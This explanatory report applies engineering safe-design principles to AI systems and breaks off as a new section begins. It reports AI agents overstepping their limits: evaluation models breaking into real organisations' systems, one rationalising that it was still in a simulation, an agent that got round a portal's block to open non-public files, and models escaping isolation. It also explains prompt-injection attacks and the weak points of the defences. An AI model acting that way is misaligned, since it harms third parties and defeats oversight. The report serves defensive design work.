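# Engineering principles of safe design applied to AI: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, negative feedback and transparency

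## What the principles are and where they come from

Safe design principles are general rules for building a system so that a fault, a mistake or an attack does as little harm as possible. Engineers worked out many of them on physical equipment such as boilers, lifts and railway signals. Computer scientists added others when many people began to share one computer, and machine-learning researchers have since proposed applying the same rules to AI. Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, lists eight such principles in the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and suggests uses for them in AI.

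In this report, a safeguard is any part of a system, whether a person, a piece of code or a model, that is meant to prevent or limit harm. The guarded model is the AI model whose errors or misuse the safeguards are meant to stop.

### The textbook's list

Hendrycks asks designers to build the principles in from the start, because fixing problems one by one as they surface gives a less robust result. He applies them to the model, the security system that controls access to it, and the organisation that builds it. His account is section 4.3 of the print edition and section 4.4 on the book's website. The bridge cable example in the table below comes from the website's page, *Safe Design Principles*.

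| Principle | Definition | Physical example | Suggested use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several components can perform each critical function, so one failure is not enough to cause an accident | A suspension-bridge cable made of many wires, which holds when a few of them break | A "moral parliament", in which simulated representatives of moral theories or stakeholders negotiate and vote on what the AI should do |
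| Transparency | Operators know enough about how the system works to interact with it safely | A pilot who knows how to switch the autopilot on and how to override it | Research that gives operators a view of a model's internal decision-making |
| Separation of duties | Several agents run the subprocesses, so no single one can misuse the whole system | Two chemicals that can explode when mixed, in separate cupboards, with a different person in charge of each | Many narrow models, each specialised in one task, instead of one general model |
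| Least privilege | Each agent has the minimum access that its tasks require | Locks on those two cupboards | No internet connection, and no high-level administrator access to confidential information |
| Fail-safes | The system is safe even if it fails | Lift brakes that only the tension in the cables holds open, and that clamp onto the rails when the tension goes | A monitor that halts the AI when its confidence drops too low or the likelihood of harm climbs too high; a kill switch for all instances |
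| Antifragility | The system learns from failures and becomes less likely to fail again | Bone that grows denser under load | Models that go on learning after deployment |
| Negative feedback | Built-in processes scale operations down if operators lose control | Sweating when the body overheats | AI watchdogs that notice when an AI is becoming too powerful and trigger a response, such as cutting its internet connection or resetting it to an earlier version |
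| Defence in depth | Several principles work together, since every safety feature has weaknesses | Masks, distance and hand-washing against the same virus | Extra training to refuse harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" and AI watchdogs, all on one model |

The engineering examples in the third column are better established than the AI uses in the fourth. Lift brakes have a long record, whereas the AI uses are suggestions, and Hendrycks reports no test of any of them. Some of the AI uses also fit their principle loosely. For example, the wires in a bridge cable all do the same job, but the members of a moral parliament are included because they disagree, and the arrangement guards against one theory's verdict in an extreme case.

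In his account of the principles, Hendrycks describes the behaviour of only one AI system, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it keep learning from its conversations there. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist remarks, some of them apparently its own inventions, and it went offline after 16 hours. Hendrycks discusses Tay under antifragility and concludes that designers should think hard before they let a model adapt in surroundings they cannot control. In the website's own example of antifragility, an industrial plant investigates a major accident and changes its procedures, so the organisation learns without any model having to modify itself.

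Hendrycks adds that some principles may be less useful, or even counterproductive, in some types of system. Later in the chapter he advises against anchoring on the safety approaches of rockets or power plants. His list deserves the same caution, which means going back to the problems the principles first solved.

### Guarding against breakdown

A safety engineer's usual opponent is a part that wears out, a condition nobody foresaw or an operator who slips. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture slides for a course on system safety at MIT, gives an order of precedence for dealing with it:

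1. Try to eliminate the hazard from the design.
2. Find the causes of whatever hazards remain and make them less likely.
3. Control the hazard once it has arisen.
4. Limit the damage.

A plant that has replaced a toxic material with a harmless one needs no alarm or other protective equipment for the toxic one. Measures further down the list depend on more things working. A railway signal that drops to STOP when its cable breaks relies on a physical principle. A gas detector has to detect the gas, and then something else has to act on the reading. Leveson prefers the signal's kind of protection, which she calls passive, but concedes that it is not always feasible. She also warns that the more complex a design becomes, the more likely the protective equipment is to introduce errors itself.

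Chemical-process safety uses a similar hierarchy. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) sorts risk management into inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies. Inherent strategies include both removing a hazard and reducing it until the consequences are tolerable.

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) found four practices in general use across engineering: inherently safe design, safety factors (a bridge that can bear twice its heaviest expected load), negative feedback, and a chain of independent barriers. His examples of negative feedback are the safety valve on a steam boiler and the handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them under four headings: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail,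 and procedural safeguards.

Both works rely on decision theory's distinction between risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where nobody knows them well enough. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1000 million dollars for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and cannot easily account for its own errors. The argument applies to AI with some force, since a designer seldom has a trustworthy failure rate for a new model on a new task.

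### Guarding against an adversary

Computer security began from a different worry. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a paper of 1975, asked how to protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification. The record at the time was poor. Penetration exercises on many large general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting at information they had no right to see, and nobody had a complete method for building such systems without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty to the negative form of the requirement: the designer has to prevent every unauthorised action, including the ones that have occurred to nobody. Their eight design principles were the next best thing, a distillation of experience:

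- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Normal use does not reveal a flaw in a protection mechanism, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it (a different sense of "fail-safe" from the lift brake's).
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
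- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough.
- Least privilege: give every program and every user only the privileges that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

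Teachers still use the list. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university course in computer security, reproduces the original page word for word.

The safety and security traditions overlap more than they seem to. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error, which is a safety engineer's reason. Leveson lists software firewalls and limits on authority among her barriers, alongside fences and guard gates. But an attacker, unlike a random fault, looks for the weakest place in a safeguard and keeps returning to it, so a failure rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens under attack. Anyone who builds on a language model that the public can reach has to plan for both random faults and attacks.

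### How the list reached AI

Hendrycks attributes his principles to safety engineering, which is right for about half of them. Redundancy, fail-safes and negative feedback come from that field, as does defence in depth in the form of Hansson's chain of barriers. Least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's work on computer security, and separation of duties is closely related to their separation of privilege. Transparency has sources in both fields. Leveson wants monitors that operators can easily interpret, while Saltzer and Schroeder want designs that outsiders can review, and Hendrycks's definition follows Leveson's concern. Antifragility comes from neither field, and he credits it to a 2012 book by Nassim Nicholas Taleb.

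The safety-engineering tradition had reached machine learning some years earlier, through Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. Varshney began with what training does. Let h be the model, h(x) its prediction for an input x, y the true answer, and L(h(x), y) the loss, a number for how bad the error is. Training looks for the h that makes the average loss over m examples as small as possible:

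(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An average of this kind leaves out much of what a safety engineer cares about. The loss is an abstract distance between two answers and may not correspond to human harm. The examples may not resemble the cases the model will be used on, and a model with a good average may still do badly on the handful of patients a doctor uses it for. Varshney therefore defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) where the outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. He then looked for a counterpart to each of the four headings that Möller and Hansson use.

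For inherently safe design he proposed models that people can interpret, with inputs that are causally connected to the outcome. For safety reserves he proposed a worst-case test. If θ stands for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, the designer compares each model's risk under θ with the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew θ, then chooses the model whose largest gap, over all θ, is smallest. For safe fail he proposed the reject option, under which a model that is not confident declines to answer and passes the case to a person. For procedural safeguards he proposed careful interface design, along with open code and data that the public can audit.

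Varshney's warning about the reject option also applies to the confidence monitor in Hendrycks's table. A classifier normally reports low confidence when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers. In regions where it had no training examples, the position of that boundary is guesswork, so distance from it means very little. Varshney therefore advised always sending rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

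Inherently safe design has held up least well of the four. Varshney had in mind models for medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a modeller can choose a simple form and accept some loss of accuracy. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) pointed out that explaining a complex model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to decide. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged inherently safe AI to be far off and focused on safe fail and safety margins.

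Hendrycks's list has separate origins. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists seven principles in one paragraph. They include loose coupling, which means arranging components so that a failure in one does not quickly cascade through the rest, but not yet antifragility or negative feedback. The paper's references include a 2020 handbook on secure and reliable software and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, but not Varshney, Saltzer and Schroeder, or Möller and Hansson. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) then recommended safe design principles to AI laboratories, including redundancy, separation of duties and fail-safe design. The textbook credits the 2022 paper for six of its eight principles. It omits loose coupling, although the website's answer key still gives that as the principle behind a driver keeping a safe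 distance from the car in front.

Other writers list different principles. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that the list in his own textbook did not match the classic one. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogues a much wider range of strategies for systems built on language models, including rebalancing a portfolio of risks. The companion report on AI agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts least privilege first, followed by traceable identity and auditability, which Hendrycks does not list separately. No list of eight therefore has special authority, and a designer gets more from asking what each principle assumes about the parts of a system and whether a learned model meets those assumptions.

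### What changes when the part is a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the parameters by running the program on examples, measuring the error, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A general-purpose model has learned from broad data and can do many tasks that nobody built it specifically to do. A familiar example is a language model, which learns to continue text and can then summarise a contract or write code. Ordinary software can turn the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and the model and software together are then called an agent.

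Such a model differs from a valve or a conventional program in three ways that matter for safe design.

A tester can check a valve against its rated pressure, or a payroll program against its requirements. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on software products with machine-learning components, argues that learned models have no meaningful functional specification to test against, and that people sometimes cannot even say what a correct output would be. It recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and getting safety from the system around it. It illustrates this with Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thickening the tank's walls, like making a model more accurate, makes failure less likely, but if the tank does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer.

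Copies of a model share every flaw because their parameters are identical, so an input that misleads one will tend to mislead the other. Two wires in a bridge cable corrode at different rates, so one can outlast the other. In this respect, a model differs more from a valve than from a conventional program, because copies of a program also share their bugs; software errors, as Leveson notes, are design errors. But a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line, while a learned model has no such line.

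A language model can take its input as instructions. A competent programmer can make sure that a payroll program never runs an employee's surname as a command, but a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in a document or web page, which the model then follows. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes defences that separate the part of an agent that plans its actions from the part that processes incoming results, much as operating systems have long separated their core from users' programs. The survey adds that research of this kind has mostly dealt with simplified environments, and that the separation makes the agent somewhat less useful.

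These differences bear hardest on any principle that counts on one component to work when another has failed. Two failures are independent when knowing that one component has failed does not change the chance that the other has. The chance that both fail is then the product of the separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause, so backups fail along with the components they back up. (Leveson distinguishes this from common-mode failure, in which components fail in the same way but possibly for different reasons.) Suppose two brakes each fail in one emergency stop out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together once in a million stops. If every failure comes from a fluid line the brakes share, both fail once in a thousand stops, and the second brake adds no protection. Hendrycks's rule of thumb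 that each extra layer of defence removes about nine-tenths of the remaining risk relies on a similar assumption of independence.

Leveson says that a monitor should be independent of the device it watches, but that this is hard to achieve because the same mistaken assumption can enter the design of both. Independence is even harder to achieve when the safeguard is itself a learned model, such as a classifier that screens requests. It may have been trained on much the same data as the model it guards, and an attacker's text may reach both. A check written in ordinary code shares none of that training, and a person can read and test its explicit rules, but its author can still share a wrong assumption with the rest of the project team. Several entries in Hendrycks's last column, most clearly the AI watchdogs, are likely to be models guarding other models.

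A principle's value in an AI system therefore depends on whether the assumption behind it holds for a learned, general-purpose model, and whether it still holds when the safeguard is a similar model. Redundancy assumes that failures are at least partly independent. Least privilege assumes that someone can say in advance what a job requires. A fail-safe assumes that there is a safe state, which the system can enter on failure without causing harm, and in many cases that there is enough warning to reach it.

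The following sections apply these questions to the principles in the order a designer would consider them, which is based more on Leveson than on the textbook's numbering. Removing the hazard comes first. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a general-purpose model is free of harmful behaviour, so the designer must remove most of the hazard outside the model, by limiting what it can reach. The next sections cover a second check on the model's work, the division of that work among several parties, and the choice of what happens when something fails. Negative feedback and the operators' understanding of the system follow. The safeguards as a whole come last, because a designer can judge how they work together only once they are all in place.

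## Limiting what the model can reach: least privilege

Least privilege limits the damage a model can do, even if nobody predicted how the model would go wrong. An assistant with no access to the payroll file will not leak it, whatever mistake or attack prompts it to try. However, the designer has to know in advance what job the model will do.

### Granting access one step at a time

For a system built around a model, the procedure has four parts:

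1. List the steps of the task.
2. For each step, write down the data, tools and network addresses it needs, and for how long. Grant those and nothing else.
3. Enforce the grant with ordinary code outside the model. The model can only request an action; the code compares the request with the grant, then carries it out or refuses.
4. Withdraw each permission when its step ends.

Telling the model in its prompt to stay out of a folder does not enforce the restriction, because the model may misread the instruction or follow other text that contradicts it.

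Permissions also have to be specific. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on protecting business systems, points out that an agent with general permission to send email can still leak confidential data in a plausible message. The agent's permission should be closer to "may send one message to this address, containing only an arrival time."

Removing permissions that are no longer justified is easy to neglect. O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection* describes a test in which customer data left a company's system for a domain on its trusted list. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it. The traffic passed every control as legitimate because nobody had removed the domain from the list.

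Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Anna has invited me to her workshop. Book a train and a hotel for up to £600, and let her know when I'll arrive." The convenient design gives the assistant access to the user's whole mailbox, a web browser and a saved bank card for as long as the assistant is installed. The table compares that design with one that follows the procedure.

| Step | Narrow grant | Worst outcome under the broad grant | Worst outcome under the narrow grant |
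|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invitation | Read Anna's messages from the past month, for one minute | A hidden instruction in anyone's email makes the assistant collect or delete private mail | The assistant picks the wrong message from Anna |
| Extract the dates and the town | One call to a model without tools, which must return two dates and a place name | The model obeys text in the invitation and has every tool available | Wrong dates or the wrong town |
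| Search for trains and hotels | Queries to two booking sites, with no access to the mailbox or card | A web page makes the assistant send private mail elsewhere | A page steers the assistant to a poor offer |
| Pay | Payments to the chosen companies, £600 in total, within ten minutes of the user's approval | Purchases up to the card's limit | The user approves a bad booking and loses up to £600 |
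| Tell Anna | One message to her entry in the user's address book, giving only the arrival time | Messages to anyone in the user's name, with private mail attached | Anna expects the user at the wrong time |

Under the broad grant, a single malicious email can cause any of the outcomes in the third column, because all the permissions are open at once. The narrow grants don't make the assistant reliable, since the user can still lose £600 and a weekend, but they do limit the loss to an amount the user knows in advance.

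### Why general-purpose assistants get broad access

The table was possible only because the task had five known steps. Tomorrow the same user may ask the assistant to dispute a bill or reorganise a shared folder, and its designer cannot list the steps of requests that nobody has made yet. The usual answer is a standing grant that covers everything the assistant might be asked to do. If P(t) is the set of permissions that task t needs, a standing grant for n tasks has to contain

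P(t₁) ∪ P(t₂) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)

although each task uses only its own P(t). Each new kind of task that the product supports therefore widens the access that is open during all the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents become more exposed to attack as they gain broader access to tools and outside data. Demand pushes the same way. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by a security company, lists what practitioners want from an agent: it should read their data, understand the outside context and take action.

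The alternative is to decide which permissions to grant separately for each request. No person can do that every time, so a model tends to end up deciding what a model may do. The risk depends on what the deciding model has read.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its legitimate access on behalf of the wrong party. Similarly, a clerk who is entitled to open an archive might fetch a confidential file because a forged note misled him about whose request it was.

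Prompt injection turns an assistant into such a clerk. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. Sophos writes that the agent follows the injected instructions "with the user's privileges". An ordinary permission check does not stop an injected instruction to send email, because the user's assistant is allowed to send email.

Better training makes a model harder to fool but offers no guarantee, because instructions and data still reach it as one stream of text. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a document on agent security warning that agents that plan, act and plan again face a higher risk, because malicious data can take over at each round. Filters that look for suspicious text have a similar weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that each new detector leads attackers to find a new way round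 it. It favours defences based on provenance (where a piece of data came from), because code can record that without understanding the text.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a defence of this kind from Google DeepMind. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. One plans and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Applied to Anna's invitation, the process runs as follows:

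1. The privileged model receives the user's request. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the invitation, extract the dates, search, pay, reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from the email, the interpreter hands the text to the quarantined model. That model returns a value in a fixed form, such as a date, and the privileged model never sees it.
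4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. One policy might refuse to send a message to any address that came from the text of an email.

An instruction hidden in the invitation cannot add a step, because the plan was finished before any model read the invitation. It can still change a value in the plan, such as the date of the train. The tags and policies are meant to limit the harm from such changes.

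CaMeL also partly solves the problem of unknown tasks, because a model that has read only trusted text writes a new step-by-step plan for each request. This does not work for requests such as "Do what my landlord's letter asks", where the steps themselves are in untrusted text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call such tasks a fundamental limitation of these designs.

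#### What the protection costs

Several groups re-ran CaMeL in 2026. They agree that it stops nearly all the attacks in the standard tests but substantially reduces the amount of useful work the system completes. Their estimates of that reduction differ widely.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks, each shared among several agents. With CaMeL on every agent, task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark with planted injections, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show that it is immune, since stronger attacks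 have succeeded against every frontier model tested in large-scale trials.

They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures measure only the task success lost to isolation. Policies can reduce task success by as much again. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its task success on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection.

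Two other groups ran CaMeL on all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 tasks, though they ran no unprotected agent for comparison. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed 29 tasks and SecureClaw 59, and that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The figure of 29 comes from a competitor's adaptation of the software, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. Even so, a designer should expect CaMeL to complete fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, by a margin that users will notice but that shrinks with a stronger model.

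#### Where the guarantee stops

The interpreter protects only what its tags cover. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A plan can reveal something about a secret through a branch it does not take. Code outside the interpreter can also retry a refused run, and each refusal reveals a little more about the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that one plan in a tagged two-model design of the same type never sends out the protected message, whatever the quarantined model does. The proof does not cover every plan, because tags that follow data but ignore branches can miss a leak. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags branches too.

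Protected agents that are secure alone can also become vulnerable when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent passed a summary of some records to another as part of an instruction. The second agent treated the whole message as if it came from its user, including text an attacker had planted in the records. Their revised design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of their attacks succeeded against it, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

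CaMeLoT, the successor that Nikolaou and colleagues built, inspects the plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time, whereas CaMeLoT can check rules about order, which makes it possible to write the withdrawal of a permission as a formula. In its notation, AG means "at every point on every possible path". A rule for the travel assistant could be

AG(send_confirmation ⇒ AG ¬read_mailbox)

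which forbids the plan to open the mailbox at any point after the confirmation has gone out. In a test based on a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught seven out of seven deliberately unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds and says little about which of the two is safer overall.

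### A simpler rule: two properties out of three

Few teams will build an interpreter that tracks every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule they can apply to a design on paper. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
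- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should not act without supervision, such as a person approving each action, if it needs to access private data, process untrusted content, and either communicate externally or change state. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which has the same first two items but only outside communication as the third. Meta added changes of state, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

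The reasoning is that a serious theft requires three steps: the attacker's text gets in, the agent reaches something valuable, and the result gets out. Blocking any one of them prevents the theft. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients. Meta's travel assistant can read untrusted text and reach private data, but its outside actions are restricted. It asks the user to confirm every booking or payment, and it opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might research on the open web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

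The Rule of Two is easier to implement than CaMeL but much coarser, because it treats everything in a session as contaminated once untrusted text has entered. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can let one task combine all three properties. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. An internal coding agent with B and C satisfies it and can still break a production system by accident. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no trials. A known weakness of the rule's approval step is that users may click through a warning without reading it.

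### Knowledge as a permission

A model also has access to whatever it learned in training, and no code controls its access to its own parameters. An administrator can't switch off a model's knowledge of virology for an hour, as they could its access to a mailbox. A designer who wants to limit what a model knows has to do so before or during training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training data would do it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One model saw everything. For the others, the team removed documents about biology that might help someone build a weapon, using two stages:

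1. A program searched each document for words on a list of suspect terms. More than 90% of documents passed at once.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

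The team measured the unwanted knowledge with harmless questions on related topics. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge.

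The more important result was that the filtered models resisted tampering. Anyone who downloads a model can continue its training, and a few hundred steps usually undo safety measures that developers add after the main training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what the best existing methods withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, because they had never learned it.

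The protection fails when someone supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a paper's abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could supply such text just as easily, so internet access can undo some of the filter's effect. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

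Filtering training data appears to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, and they suggest that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Their models were small and weaker than others of their size, so the results may not apply to a frontier system.

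A footnote in the paper suggests how a company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the weakness. It could train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a database, and connect the database only for trusted users. Access to the knowledge would then be an ordinary permission again, which code could grant to a vetted virologist and later withdraw.

### The internet connection

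Hendrycks's first suggestion for least privilege is to give AIs no internet connection. By 2026, that advice ruled out much of what companies built agents to do. Two disclosures that year show what happens when a limit on internet access is intended but not enforced, or when nobody sets one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which its Claude models had reached real systems. The models were meant to attack fictional companies inside a closed environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. By the time of publication, Anthropic had managed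 to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

The machines had too much network access, since the exercise needed connections only inside the closed environment. The textbook's advice had been adopted, but nobody had tested whether it was in force. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

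That left the sentence in the prompt as the only barrier, and because it was false, it did harm by leading the models to take real systems for part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, though it notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The variation is a reason for designers not to let containment depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic also thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope might have prevented the breaches. Such a prompt would be worth having, but a blocked connection works whether or not the model understands the prompt.

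In the second case, the agent was supposed to be online. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access in June to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened during a training exercise and that the portal initially blocked the agent's request. The agent then got round the restriction and opened non-public files. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's government says that OpenAI learned of the activity in August and did not report it until 10 September.

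The task called for published information, but the agent could access anything it could get a website to return. The portal's access control should have kept visitors out of the non-public files, but it failed. The Australian investigation is also examining why government systems did not detect the breach. Still, OpenAI should not have relied on every website being secure. It said that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI could have enforced its intentions in advance with code between the agent and the web that limited the agent to published pages on approved sites, or stopped the run for human review after a refusal.

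### Limits that code cannot express

A flaw in the code that enforces a limit can let a model past it, as in that July's Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in the isolation. Even code that works correctly can't help if it has no rule to apply. CaMeL's policies depend on tools with clear meanings. A policy can judge a request to send a certain message to a certain address. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen asks to click at a certain point, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is displayed.

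Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes out every branch the task might need before any model processes the screen, and a quarantined vision model then describes what is on it. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard benchmark. Text on the screen could not add an action to the plan, but it could still mislead the vision model and so make the interpreter follow a branch the attacker preferred. Because no simple rule about screen coordinates can prevent this, Foerster and colleagues tried checking the vision model's output against the page's underlying code and against a second model. They designed attacks that exposed weaknesses in both checks, and they expect any defence to be probabilistic.

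Least privilege therefore works best for learned models where ordinary code can define and enforce the limit, as with a spending cap, a closed network or a list of permitted recipients. Such code can block an action without analyzing the model. The principle weakens wherever a model decides what is permitted, whether by describing the screen, writing a plan that allows too much or approving another model's request for access. Designers can find these weak points by checking, for each limit, what would block the action if the model attempted it anyway.

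## Adding a second check and working out what it is worth: redundancy

A model with least privilege can still do harm. An assistant that is allowed to send Anna one message can put the wrong time in it, and a model that answers questions from the public can give a dangerous answer without using any tool. The designer next adds a check, which is anything that inspects the model's input or output and stops what looks harmful. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops.

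Every check misses something, so designers tend to add a second one. How much the second check helps depends on how often it misses the same cases as the first.

### What a second check saves

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the second check stops nine-tenths of what got past the first. If their misses overlap, it stops less. The usual measure of overlap is φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. For two checks with the same miss rate, φ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same cases. If p is the miss rate of each check, then

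P(both miss) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and φ = 0.39, this comes to 0.01 + 0.035, or about 4.5%. The second check now stops only 55% of what got past the first. The value 0.39 comes from an experiment described below, in which language models graded text, so it only illustrates the size of the effect. Two safety checks could overlap much more or much less. If the miss rates differ, and the second check's is q, the formula becomes

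P(both miss) = pq + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Both formulas apply to a system that stops when either check raises an alarm. The alternative is a majority vote, which needs at least three checks. The table compares the two rules for independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful cases and stop 5% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% |
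| Two checks, either can stop the action | 1% | 9.8% |
| Three checks, any can stop the action | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three checks, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Letting any one check stop the action makes sense when a miss does far more harm than a delay, but it causes many delays. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, three such checks catch nearly all of them but also stop about 14,000 harmless requests. A majority vote makes more sense when the two kinds of error are about equally bad, as when a grader picks the better of two essays. Most research on panels of language models measures majority votes, so its accuracy figures do not apply directly to a safeguard that any one check can trigger.

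### Twenty-seven programs for one task

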